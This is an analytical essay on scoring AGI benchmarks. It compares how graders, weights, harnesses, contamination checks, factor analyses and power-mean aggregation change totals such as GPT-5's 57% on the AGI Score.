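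These thresholds also distort comparisons over time. Under the 5% limit on hallucination, cutting a model's rate from 50% to 6% would add nothing to its score, but cutting it from 6% to 4% could add all 4 points, even though the first improvement would matter far more to users. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on this item, so we can't tell from their scores whether GPT-5 had improved.

### Points, levels and percentiles

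The AGI Score converts each result into points. Graders only have to decide whether a system has passed, which is quick but discards most of the information in the test result.

The OECD, an international organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines nine scales in its *AI Capability Indicators* (2025), covering abilities such as language, vision and social interaction. Each scale has five levels, each with a written description of what a system can do at that level. The top level corresponds to the full human ability. Experts compare the evidence about current systems with these descriptions.

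Readers learn more from a described level than from "2 out of 4", and experts can keep the description when a benchmark goes out of date. However, AI systems often have uneven abilities, so a system may do some of what level 4 requires while failing at part of level 3. The experts then have to decide which failures matter. Moving from level 2 to level 3 may also take more or less progress than moving from level 4 to level 5.

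*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) scores AI systems by percentile against skilled adults. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile, an "expert" system reaches the 90th, and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper rates generality separately from performance, so a superhuman chess program can still be narrow.

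Burnell and colleagues also use percentiles, but with their broader sample of adults and a separate result for each faculty. They would test both the system and the people, then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. A system below the median in any faculty would have a significant cognitive weakness. One above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real-world situations. One at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because even a good sample can miss part of the human range.

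One possible standard is to require a system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify, and one exceptional participant could raise that standard substantially.

Each faculty needs several tasks, and their results have to be combined before calculating a percentile. The simplest way is to aggregate them directly, but Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory might work better. This statistical method uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate both a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question. A system that solves hard questions but misses easy ones would then stand out as unusual, whereas a simple average would hide that pattern.

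Percentiles can exaggerate small errors on easy tasks. If almost everyone can repeat a list of five words perfectly, a system that makes one slip lands near the bottom, even though the slip may not matter, so scorers should report the raw result beside the percentile. Percentiles are still the best of the three scales for judging whether a machine matches people, provided that the human testing is funded. Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with profiles of three hypothetical systems and do not score any real ones in their paper.

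### How two careful graders can disagree

Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to produce different totals. They admit some of their tests are more precise than others but think the descriptions and examples are clear enough to work from. Readers can then decide whether a grader's judgment was reasonable.

Hallucination looks like one of the more precise items. Graders turn off external tools and apply the 5% limit to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. But a system can decline to answer, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify whether the rate is a share of all questions or only of those the system answered.

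Suppose a system is asked 1,000 questions, declines to answer 600 and gets 40 of the remaining 400 wrong. One grader divides 40 by 1,000, gets 4% and awards all 4 points. Another divides 40 by 400, gets 10% and awards none. A model with GPT-5's other grades would total 61% with the first grader and 57% with the second.

Both graders have good reasons. A user who asks many questions may care about the total number of false answers, which favors the first calculation. But someone who has just received an answer wants to know how likely it is to be false, which the second calculation addresses.

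The graders could also disagree about what else to test. Several of the sample questions contain a false premise, such as one that asks about the context for a famous line in Winston Churchill's 1961 inaugural address, a speech he never gave. The questions in SimpleQA have real answers, so a system might do well on them and still make up a story about Churchill. This system would get the points from a grader who used only SimpleQA, but not from one who also used the sample questions.

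Chance can also decide the grade. Burnell and colleagues note that a generative AI system can give very different results when a task is repeated, especially if the task has many steps. If a system's hallucination rate were 4.8% in one run and 5.2% in the next, its score would differ by 4 points for no meaningful reason. Burnell and colleagues recommend quantifying this uncertainty, along with the uncertainty from poorly written tasks and from tests that don't isolate the intended ability, but the AGI Score doesn't include a margin of error.

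GPT-5's published total was 58% in the first version of the paper and 57% in a later one. One point is the full value of an item such as planning or musical judgment, so two reasonable graders might easily differ by that much. Anyone who publishes a total should also publish the questions, the system's answers and the rule for each calculation, so that others can find the source of a disagreement.

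### The bare model or the whole system

Long-term memory storage raises a different problem, because graders may disagree about what they are testing. In one of the AGI Score's examples, a user tells a system to "always use the Oxford comma". After a week's worth of other experiences, the grader asks the system to write something and checks whether it follows the rule without a reminder.

Many chat products can save a note about a user's preferences and insert it into later conversations, so a product could pass this test even though its language model had learned nothing. Graders must turn off external tools for these tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether a built-in file of notes is external, so graders might disagree about whether to turn it off.

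This dispute is related to what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", in which a system's strengths in one area make up for a serious weakness in another. Their main example is the context window, the amount of text and other material a model can take in at once. A large one can substitute for long-term memory, but only until the session ends.

The AGI Score gives credit for a large context window elsewhere. Handling a long document helps a system earn points for reading, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat the context window as a form of working memory. But they object to relying on it in place of long-term memory. One example they suggest of long-term memory is a module that continually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, in response to experience.

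Hendrycks and colleagues worry that people who overlook workarounds such as long inputs and search tools will misjudge when AGI will arrive. In their tests, they disable search for common sense and hallucination but allow it for current affairs, where sample questions include who the US president is. The exception is sensible for a model whose training ended months ago, but the current affairs score then depends partly on how well the model searches.

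Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system because companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may not be easy to separate. Even if graders could isolate the model, its results wouldn't show how the product performs when people use it. They also point out that the human brain has specialized parts, but intelligence tests measure how those parts perform together.

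They acknowledge that this approach makes a model's apparent intelligence depend partly on its harness, the software that supplies it with tools, memory and context. They compare this to deciding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can look up events online, a history quiz measures its searching more than its memory. At a minimum, they say, human participants should have the same tools as the AI system.

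The choice of harness alone could decide a grade. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark of unfamiliar games with a plain harness, and 95% with a harness that its developer designed to manage the model's context. With a pass mark of 90%, the model would fail with the first harness and pass with the second.

The lower figure would be fairer for comparing models from different companies, provided that graders tested them all with the same plain harness. The higher figure would be more relevant to someone who wants to know what the model can do with software built for it. The developer's harness manages context by choosing which earlier information to keep in front of the model, so it might do some work that a checklist would credit to memory.

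Testing the bare model is better for finding out which abilities it lacks, and testing the whole system for finding out what it can do. A grader can do both, but should not credit a system with unaided memory if other software stored the information during the test.

Reynolds proposes separating harmful workarounds from useful ones by testing a system with all its supports, then with weakened supports, and finally with none. Graders might weaken a searchable database, for example, by corrupting or removing 30% of its entries. In his hypothetical example, one system relies on a searchable database, and its retrieval score falls from 80% to 70% and then 65%. Another relies on a large context window, and its score falls from 80% to 45% and then 20%. In his view, the database helps an ability the first system already has, while the context window substitutes for one the second system lacks. He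 would base a system's score on its performance with weakened or minimal supports.

This procedure would give graders much better information than a single test with everything turned on. But Reynolds goes too far when he treats a steep drop as proof that the full score was inflated. A lawyer without case files would do far worse too, yet the firm would still be right to judge the lawyer with the files available. A steep drop matters when the support is likely to fail in practice, or when someone claims that the model has the ability by itself. Shrinking the context window is an especially doubtful test because the model may be unable to read the whole question.

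### Testing more than once

Reynolds also objects to grading a system in a single session. He imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning, then only 30% on similar problems in a new session 24 hours later. The AGI Score would record the 70%.

His example is puzzling for a language model whose weights stay fixed, because the model should do about as well the next day, apart from random variation. A large drop would probably mean that something from the first session was missing, such as a tool or worked examples earlier in the conversation. The objection also doesn't apply to memory storage, since Hendrycks and colleagues already require those tests to take place in a new session. The objection is more convincing as a case for changing the conditions between tests than for waiting.

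Reynolds proposes three measures of stability, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The profile stability index shows whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses when graders add delays, remove supports or reword questions. Graders calculate the correlation between the system's ten domain scores before and after each change, average the correlations and rescale the result. A value of 1 means the pattern stayed the same, and 0.5 means the old and new patterns were unrelated. The index would still be 1 if every domain score fell by half, so Reynolds also reports how far the average score fell.

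The error-decay index measures whether a system learns from feedback within a task. The system typically gets five attempts, and the grader gives it minimal feedback after each one except the last. If its error rate falls steadily from 80% to 20%, it has removed three-quarters of its errors and scores 0.75. It would score less if its error rate rose between some attempts.

The durable learning index is the most useful of the three for a checklist, because it measures an ability that current scores show as missing. A grader teaches the system new facts, procedures or concepts and tests it immediately. The grader then tests it again in fresh sessions after 24 hours, 72 hours and seven days, without tools or any text from the earlier sessions. The formula is:

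**Durable learning index = the average, over all items and delays, of min(1, later score ÷ score right after teaching)**

The "min" gives a system no extra credit for doing better later than at first. Suppose a system scores 0.8 right after learning a procedure, then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on the three later tests. It has kept 75%, 50% and 25% of its original performance, so its index for that item is 0.5. A system with no lasting memory would score close to 0 on facts it couldn't guess.

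The index separates forgetting from failing to learn by comparing each later score with the system's initial score. The AGI Score's storage items don't separate the two. But a system that learns only 20% of the material and retains all of it would get a perfect 1 on the index, so graders need to report the initial score too.

Reynolds would exclude items with a baseline accuracy below 0.1 or above 0.95, to remove what the system can't learn and what it already knows. For the index to work, graders would have to apply the upper limit before teaching and the lower limit afterward. If they applied the upper limit after teaching, they would exclude a phone number just because the system repeated it perfectly a moment after hearing it.

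Reynolds designed the indices for laboratories to adopt. The values in his examples are illustrative and were not measured on real systems. He suggests that a person might retain 85% of such material after a day and 70% after a week, depending on its difficulty, but he wants results from several model families before anyone sets official thresholds for AI.

### Contamination

A system can also earn points it doesn't deserve if its training data included the test. AI researchers call this contamination. It can happen by accident, because many benchmarks are public and models learn from huge collections of web pages. Hendrycks and colleagues say AI companies also sometimes "juice" their results by training on questions identical or very similar to those in a test.

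To guard against this, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions or asking different ones of the same kind. For example, a grader could change the names and numbers in an arithmetic problem. If the system solved the original but fails the new version, it probably relied on memory or on some detail of the wording, and it hasn't shown that it can do arithmetic. Many of the AGI Score's pass marks depend on checks like this. However, they don't say how large a drop should make a system lose its points, so graders may differ here too.

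Rewording questions offers less protection when a company has trained its system on thousands of variations of the same problem. Reynolds suggests choosing the changes at random for each evaluation and publishing the details only afterward. Developers would know that graders might reword questions or remove tools, but they couldn't prepare for the particular combination.

Burnell and colleagues would go further and keep the test questions private, which they consider important because so many good benchmarks are already public. When they wrote their paper, they were working with academic researchers to build new, private tests. They would also vary the format, for example by mixing multiple-choice and open questions, so that a system couldn't do well just by being good at one format.

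Keeping test questions private makes the results harder for others to check. Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets of Raven's matrices for the induction item, so an outsider can repeat the procedure with other puzzles but can't confirm GPT-5's 2 points on the originals. Burnell and colleagues propose that an independent third party audit both the tasks and the results. An auditor could inspect the questions without publishing them. But a grader who tests a commercial model over the internet still has to send each question to the company's servers, so private questions need replacing from time to time. The graders then have to show that the new set is as hard as the old one.

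## Setting the weights

Once every item has a grade, scorers who want a total have to decide how much each grade should count. The AGI Score is a weighted average, so scorers multiply each domain's score by its weight and add the results. The weights sum to 100%, so giving more weight to one domain leaves less for the others.

### Equal weights

Equal weights reward breadth, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues chose them. A company can't reach a high total by perfecting mathematics and reasoning alone, since those two domains supply at most 20 points. Equal weights also leave less room for favoritism, because a scorer who sets each domain's weight separately can help a preferred model by giving more weight to the domains it does best in.

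Reynolds replies that equal weighting "isn't neutral", because it amounts to a strong claim that all ten abilities matter equally. He imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage. It gets 9 points from those two domains, the same as a system with the scores reversed. But he argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, whereas one that retains nothing can't build on its experience.

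Equal weights need a defense like any others. They also make an ability's share of the total depend on how the makers divided the domains. As Reynolds notes, CHC theory has one broad ability that covers both storing and retrieving long-term memories. The AGI Score splits it into two domains, so memory gets 20% of the total. If they were merged, with storage and retrieval counting equally, each of the nine domains would be worth about 11%, and GPT-5 would score 61% instead of 57%.

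Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and they describe theirs as one of many possible configurations.

### Weights inside the domains

The domains are weighted equally, but the items within them are not. Induction, for example, is worth 4% of the total, while planning and moving a mouse quickly are worth 1% each.

If the items within each domain counted equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 53%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 26%. GPT-5's score would drop most in hearing, from 60% to 33%. It earned all 4 points for speech recognition and 2 of the 3 for its voice, but nothing for phonetics, rhythm or musical judgment, which are worth only 1 point each.

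There is a good case for giving speech recognition more points than rhythm, since more everyday activities depend on it. But that is a judgment about importance, which equal weighting was supposed to avoid. Giving all 47 items the same weight, regardless of domain, wouldn't avoid it either. Speed would get 21% of the total just because the checklist divides it more finely, into ten items.

### Weights from human test scores

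Reynolds would weight each domain by its centrality, or how much the rest of intelligence depends on it. Ideally, researchers would measure this by experiment. They could weaken one ability in a system and see how far the others fall, or strengthen it and see whether the whole system becomes more stable. Outsiders can't easily do this to a commercial model, and doing it to people would be unethical. As a starting point, he proposes a formula that needs no experiments on AI:

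**Weight = λ × share of general-factor loadings + (1 − λ) × share of structural importance**

A domain's loading is how strongly people's scores in that domain correlate with the general factor, the single dimension at the top of CHC theory. Reasoning usually has a high loading and processing speed a lower one. Each domain's share is its loading divided by the sum of all ten loadings. Structural importance is the scorer's estimate of how much other abilities depend on the domain. For example, a system can't accumulate knowledge if it can't store anything new.

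The number λ (lambda) sets the balance between the two sources. Reynolds keeps it between 0.6 and 0.9 because he trusts decades of human test data more than assumptions about causes. A domain with 12% of the loadings and 4% of the structural importance would have a weight of 8.8% with λ at 0.6 and 11.2% with λ at 0.9.

He also gives an illustrative set of weights, but not the loadings, structural shares or value of λ that would produce them. The table applies these weights to the two models.

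| Domain | Equal weight | Reynolds's weight | GPT-4's points with his weights | GPT-5's points with his weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 10% | 14% | 0 | 9.8 |
| General knowledge | 10% | 13% | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Mathematics | 10% | 13% | 5.2 | 13 |
| Reading and writing | 10% | 12% | 7.2 | 12 |
| Working memory | 10% | 12% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Visual processing | 10% | 8% | 0 | 3.2 |
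| Auditory processing | 10% | 8% | 0 | 4.8 |
| Long-term memory storage | 10% | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 10% | 7% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Speed | 10% | 6% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100%** | **29.8** | **63.9** |

GPT-4's score rises from 27% to about 30%, and GPT-5's from 57% to about 64%. Both scores rise because knowledge, reading and mathematics, where the models do well, carry more weight than storage and speed, where they do badly.

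Reynolds recommends publishing both totals. If they differ by more than 10 points, he would conclude that the model's abilities are uneven in a way that matters. If they differ by less than 5, he would consider equal weighting harmless. GPT-5's difference of 7 points falls between these limits.

The weights don't fit his argument about memory. His main complaint about equal weighting concerns systems that can't store anything new, yet he lowers the weight of storage from 10% to 7%. A system that scored zero on storage and perfectly on everything else would get 90% with equal weights and 93% with his. He also describes storage as central and hearing as peripheral, but gives hearing more weight, at 8%.

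One reason is that he, too, splits CHC theory's single memory ability in two and gives each half 7%. Human loadings are probably also a poor guide to how important storage is, because they reflect differences among people, and almost everyone can remember what happened yesterday.

The formula leaves little room to correct this because the loadings supply at least 60% of each weight. If storage had 7% of the loadings, it would need almost 40% of the structural importance to reach a weight of 20%. A scorer who shares Reynolds's concern could set storage's weight at 20% and divide the rest equally, which would lower GPT-5's total to 51%. The scorer could also combine the scores so that one very low score pulls down the whole total.

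Reynolds hopes to revise the weights once researchers have experimented on AI systems. He would add a third term for how much strengthening an ability stabilizes a system, then adjust the balance among the three terms to best predict how systems perform in use. He also wants to measure how much weakening an ability harms the others. That would test his claim about storage more directly, but the revised formula has no term for this harm.

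### Nominal and effective weights

The nominal weight a scorer assigns to a domain determines how many points the domain can add to a model's total. Even a domain with a large nominal weight may not affect comparisons between models. For example, if every model scores zero for storage, each loses 10 points and the differences between their totals don't change.

A domain's effective weight is the share of the variation in totals that it produces:

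**Effective weight = nominal weight × covariance of the domain score with the total ÷ variance of the total**

Variance measures how spread out the totals are, and covariance measures how much the domain score and the total rise and fall together. A domain has a high effective weight if models differ widely on it and the models that do well on it also have high totals. The effective weights add up to 100%, but a domain's effective weight can be negative if models with high totals tend to do badly on it.

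Suppose a checklist has two unrelated domains with nominal weights of 50% each. Scores have a standard deviation of 30 points in the first domain and 10 points in the second. The first domain then has an effective weight of 90% and the second 10%, so the ranking of models depends almost entirely on the first.

When only two models are compared, a domain's effective weight is its share of the gap between their totals. Reasoning accounts for 7 of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4, so its effective weight is 23%. Mathematics and hearing account for 6 points (20%) each, reading and vision for 4 (13%) each, working memory for 2 (7%) and general knowledge for 1 (3%).

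Storage, retrieval and speed have 30% of the nominal weight, but their effective weight is zero because they added nothing to the rise in the total score. The rise came from the other seven areas. Vision and hearing supplied a third of it, with 20% of the nominal weight.

Reynolds's weights would reduce vision and hearing's share of the gain to 23% and raise that of reasoning and mathematics from 43% to 52%. Storage, retrieval and speed contribute nothing to the gain under any weights, because the two models score the same in those domains.

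Effective weights depend on which models are being compared. If some future systems could store memories and others couldn't, storage might become one of the main reasons their totals differ, even if its nominal weight stayed the same. Anyone who publishes totals for several models can calculate the effective weights from the same scores and should report them too.

### Do AI abilities rise and fall together?

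Covariance also depends on whether models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. If they are, the choice of weights matters less for ranking them. Researchers have studied this by treating AI models like people taking an intelligence test and benchmarks like parts of the test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* takes this approach and describes the analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive. The same calculation works for models and people, but it doesn't show that they think alike.

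Two early studies came to different conclusions. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they identified as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next piece of text). They had fewer models than a typical study of people has participants, so they checked the result with a second statistical method.

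Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a single general factor in AI models' benchmark scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that their study used 591 models and 12 benchmarks, and that the factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what the benchmarks measured "achievement" rather than "intelligence", because the scores seemed to reflect learned knowledge more than skill at solving new problems.

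The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Factor analysis can find only the abilities that the tests cover, and psychologists needed decades to assemble a set that covered most of human intelligence.

Most later analyses also find one dominant dimension. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single general factor and argues that adding others would be pointless because they would correlate almost perfectly with one another. Three further analyses give percentages that can be compared with Krakauer's: *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress; *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Kearns (2026); and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, by Haznitrama,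 Ardi and Oh (2026).

| Analysis | AI models | Tests | Variation along the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | About 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half |
| Kearns | A large sample from a public leaderboard | 19 language and reasoning tasks | 72% of the variation that tasks share |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
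| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

Krakauer and Epoch AI used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation. Krakauer rescaled his five benchmarks so that each had one unit of variance, or five in total. The best weighted sum, called the first component, captured 4.5 of the five units, or 90%. He says the first component typically captures 40% to 60% in tests of people.

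The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Kearns counts only the variation that tasks have in common, which makes his figure look higher. Krakauer used few models, and his benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, all of which developers work hard to improve. Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

A simpler analysis by Epoch AI compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks give the same ranking, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as coding and mathematics.

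### What the main dimension misses

After removing the main dimension, Epoch AI found a weaker second one. Models at one end were good at working through tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five most extreme models at that end were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, so Epoch AI called the dimension "Claudiness". GPT-5 was at the opposite end. The second dimension was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's focus on coding.

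After removing the main dimension, Krakauer found that scores in hard mathematics and graduate-level science still rose together, as did scores on simple arithmetic problems and coding. But most pairs of benchmarks were now negatively correlated, which he takes as evidence of specialization beneath the general factor.

The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The main dimension weights all five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's average score. A model that scores above its own average on one benchmark must then score below it on another. With five benchmarks, this alone pushes the average correlation to about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

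He also reports that the main dimension has weakened. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. The three groups had only eight, seven and four models, and he acknowledges that four are too few to confirm a second factor. Some of the later models also scored near the maximum on older benchmarks, which leaves little variation to correlate.

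The clearest sign of a gap comes from a less familiar test, the picture version of Raven's matrices. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from psychology, including this one. The combined scores correlated strongly with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks (0.86), but scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices had almost no correlation with that average (0.09). With so few models, the true value of the second correlation could be considerably higher. Still, the result suggests that a factor drawn from popular benchmarks may not extend to the visual puzzles on the AGI Score.

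### Correlation without a shared ability

Among children aged four to fourteen, taller children tend to have larger vocabularies because they tend to be older and have had more time to learn words. Height doesn't help them learn, and no single "growth ability" produces both height and vocabulary. Differences in age, size or training could similarly cause abilities to be correlated across AI models.

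For AI models, release date has the same effect as age. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, so a sample that covers many years will show high correlations between benchmarks. One of its sets of results covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025).

Krakauer adjusted for release date by fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analyzing how far each model fell above or below the line. The main dimension's share dropped from 90% to 77%, so release date explains some but not most of the pattern, at least in his small sample.

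Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns during training, and models with more of them tend to do better at almost everything. After he removed the part of each score predictable from the number of parameters, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size.

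His own results support a weaker conclusion. Size accounted for just under half of the variation in the dominant factor. When he added size to his statistical model and also rescaled the scores to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, two large factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. Rescaling without adding size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor, which means its strength depends partly on how researchers express the scores.

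Adjusting for date and size does not remove the effects of training data. Companies train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, which contain mathematics, code, history and other subjects. A company that gathers more and better data can improve its model in all these subjects, even if learning one does not help with the others.

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general dimension. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding didn't make its models exceptional at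 advanced mathematics.

Psychologists have had the same argument about people. Krakauer distinguishes the general factor, a statistical pattern in test scores, from a general ability that might cause it. Researchers can accept that the pattern exists without accepting that cause. One alternative explanation, dating back to 1916, is that each test draws on many small mental processes, and scores correlate because different tests share some of them.

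Researchers could help decide between these explanations for AI by training a model on one subject and checking whether it improves at others that the training left out. Epoch AI suggests a test that doesn't require training a model, which is checking whether a benchmark of something unusual correlates with the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what a company's training data contained, so they can't be sure what is unusual for its models.

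### What a general factor means for the weights

When models that do well in one domain tend to do well in the others, changing the weights has little effect on which models rank highest. Suppose scores in all ten domains were equally spread out, and every pair of domains correlated at 0.73, the median in Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks. Equally weighted totals would then correlate at more than 0.99 with totals using Reynolds's weights. Scores in a single domain would correlate at 0.87 with the equally weighted total, compared with 0.32 if the domains were uncorrelated.

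Different weights can change the totals even when they leave the ranking the same. GPT-5 beats GPT-4 with either set of weights, but it scores 57% with one and 64% with the other. A stable ranking therefore doesn't support the claim "57% of the way to AGI", because that claim is about distance.

Researchers could also replace the human loadings in Reynolds's formula with loadings from AI models. In Krakauer's analysis, the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the main dimension, with values from 0.44 to 0.46, so the weights would again be nearly equal, at about a fifth each. But this would only weakly support the AGI Score's equal weights, because none of the five benchmarks tests hearing, speed or memory from one day to the next.

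A third approach is to calculate each test's weight from the data. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing the scores of models that took several of them, and models score higher on the index if they do well on the harder ones. This avoids setting weights by hand, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks, and a capability that none of them tests can't affect the result.

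Whether loadings make good weights depends on what the total is for. If the aim is to estimate a general ability, the tests that correlate most strongly with the others should get the most weight. If every item is a necessary part of AGI, as Hendrycks and colleagues' definition implies, a high loading is a poor reason to give an item more weight, because the other scores already largely predict it. Weighting by loadings would also give almost no weight to the picture version of Raven's matrices, if its correlation with other benchmarks is really near zero. Yet people average 81% on those puzzles, and no one could tell from a model's other scores that it couldn't solve them.

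## Combining the item scores into a total

Suppose a checklist has only two items, reading and memory. One system scores 90% for reading and 10% for memory, while another scores 50% for both. Both average 50%, but the first system would be much worse at any job that requires remembering what it has read. The extent to which a scoring method lets strength on one item offset weakness on another, as averaging does here, is called compensability.

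How far a high score on one ability should make up for a low score on another depends on how tasks use the abilities. Suppose there are two abilities, reading and memory. An uneven system succeeds 90% of the time at one and 10% at the other, and a balanced system succeeds 50% of the time at each. If half of all tasks need only reading and the other half need only memory, both systems complete 50% of the tasks, and the average describes them well. If every task needs both abilities, and failing at one doesn't affect the chance of failing at the other, the uneven system completes 90% × 10% = 9% of the tasks and the balanced system completes 50% × 50% = 25%.

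The AGI Score is an average, so it suits tasks that each need only one ability. Changing the weights doesn't make it suit tasks that need several, because a strong domain can offset a weak one in any weighted average.

### Power means

A scorer can control compensability with a power mean, which has one adjustable number, the exponent p:

**Power mean = (average of each score raised to the power p)^(1/p)**

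With p at −1, for example, the scorer averages the reciprocals of 90 and 10 to get 1/18, then takes the reciprocal of that to get 18%. The formula is undefined at p = 0, because it would require dividing 1 by 0, but the results approach the geometric mean as p approaches 0.

| Exponent | Name | Calculation for n scores | Uneven system (90%, 10%) | Balanced system (50%, 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
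| 1 | Arithmetic mean | Add the scores and divide by n | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | Geometric mean | Multiply the scores and take the nth root | 30% | 50% |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | Divide n by the sum of the reciprocals | 18% | 50% |
| Toward −∞ | Minimum | Take the lowest score | 10% | 50% |

Lowering the exponent reduces the uneven system's total and leaves the balanced system's total unchanged. The geometric mean suits tasks that need every ability, because it ranks systems in the same order as the product of their scores. Under the minimum, high scores can't make up for the lowest one, so a company could double a model's score in nine domains without changing its total.

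### Averaging over many exponents

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system can get a high AGI Score while failing completely at something essential, such as memory. He points out that human abilities depend on one another, so poor working memory, for example, can impair a person's reasoning. He also draws on engineering, where the weakest component often limits the whole machine.

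Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest parts, which is an odd fit with a score that averages the parts.

The argument for a strict total is weaker for abilities that a machine can use separately. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories and still got full marks in mathematics, so the missing memory didn't hold it back on those tests. Where a weakness holds back another ability, that ability's score should already be lower, and a strict total would penalize the system twice. A strict total is easiest to justify for work that needs many abilities together, such as running a project for several weeks.

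No single exponent satisfied Fourati. He considers the arithmetic mean too lenient and the harmonic mean too harsh on uneven systems, so he calculates the power mean at closely spaced exponents from −1 to 1 and averages the results:

**Coherence score = ½ × the area under the curve of power means from p = −1 to p = 1**

He applied this to the domain scores in the first version of the AGI Score paper, which gave GPT-5 58% instead of 57%.

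| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| **Coherence score** | **7%** | **24%** |

Fourati concludes that GPT-5 improved greatly on GPT-4 but is much further from general intelligence than the arithmetic mean suggests. He regards even 24% as an upper bound, because each domain score is itself an average that may hide failures. He also describes the coherence score as stable and robust, because it doesn't depend on choosing one exponent.

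### What a zero does to the total

If any score is zero, the power mean is zero at every exponent of 0 or below. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would therefore make its total zero across half the range of exponents. To avoid this, Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one millionth, which he says can be seen as the smallest detectable competence.

That number strongly affects the results. The table shows results recalculated from the domain scores that add up to 57%, so GPT-5's coherence score starts at 23% instead of 24%.

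| Floor | GPT-5, geometric mean | GPT-5, coherence score | GPT-4, coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 15% | 23% | 7% |
| One in a thousand | 31% | 28% | 8% |
| One in a hundred | 39% | 36% | 12% |

Raising the floor from one in a million to one in a hundred adds a tenth of a point to GPT-5's arithmetic mean, about 12 points to its coherence score, and 24 points to its geometric mean.

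Even the scale of the scores affects the total. Fourati's published formula uses scores from 0 to 100 with a floor of 0.000001, which is one hundred-millionth of full marks. Applied as written, it gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 10%. His figure of 16% matches a calculation on a scale from 0 to 1.

A floor of one in a million is also hard to justify, because no practical test of memory can detect such a low success rate. A system that answers none of 100 questions correctly could still have a true success rate of about 3%. A system that remembers a few things could also get a zero because it misses every pass mark. A floor of one in a hundred is easier to defend, though it is also a guess.

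The claim of robustness is therefore only partly right. GPT-5's coherence score is a little over three times GPT-4's with each of the three floors, so the comparison between the models is robust. But the 24% figure for GPT-5's progress toward AGI depends heavily on the floor, which is an arbitrary constant.

Averaging over exponents doesn't remove this problem. With the smallest floor, GPT-5 scores 23%, and exponents below 0 contribute less than one of those 23 points. Averaging over only the exponents from 0 to 1 would give 45%. The range from −1 to 1 is also a choice, and including the negative exponents roughly halves the total of any system with a zero.

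The floor also produces strange incentives. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 1% would lift its coherence score from 23% to 36%, even though a system that remembers 1% of what people tell it is barely more useful than one that remembers nothing. Raising GPT-5's speed score from 30% to 100% would lift its coherence score to only 26%.

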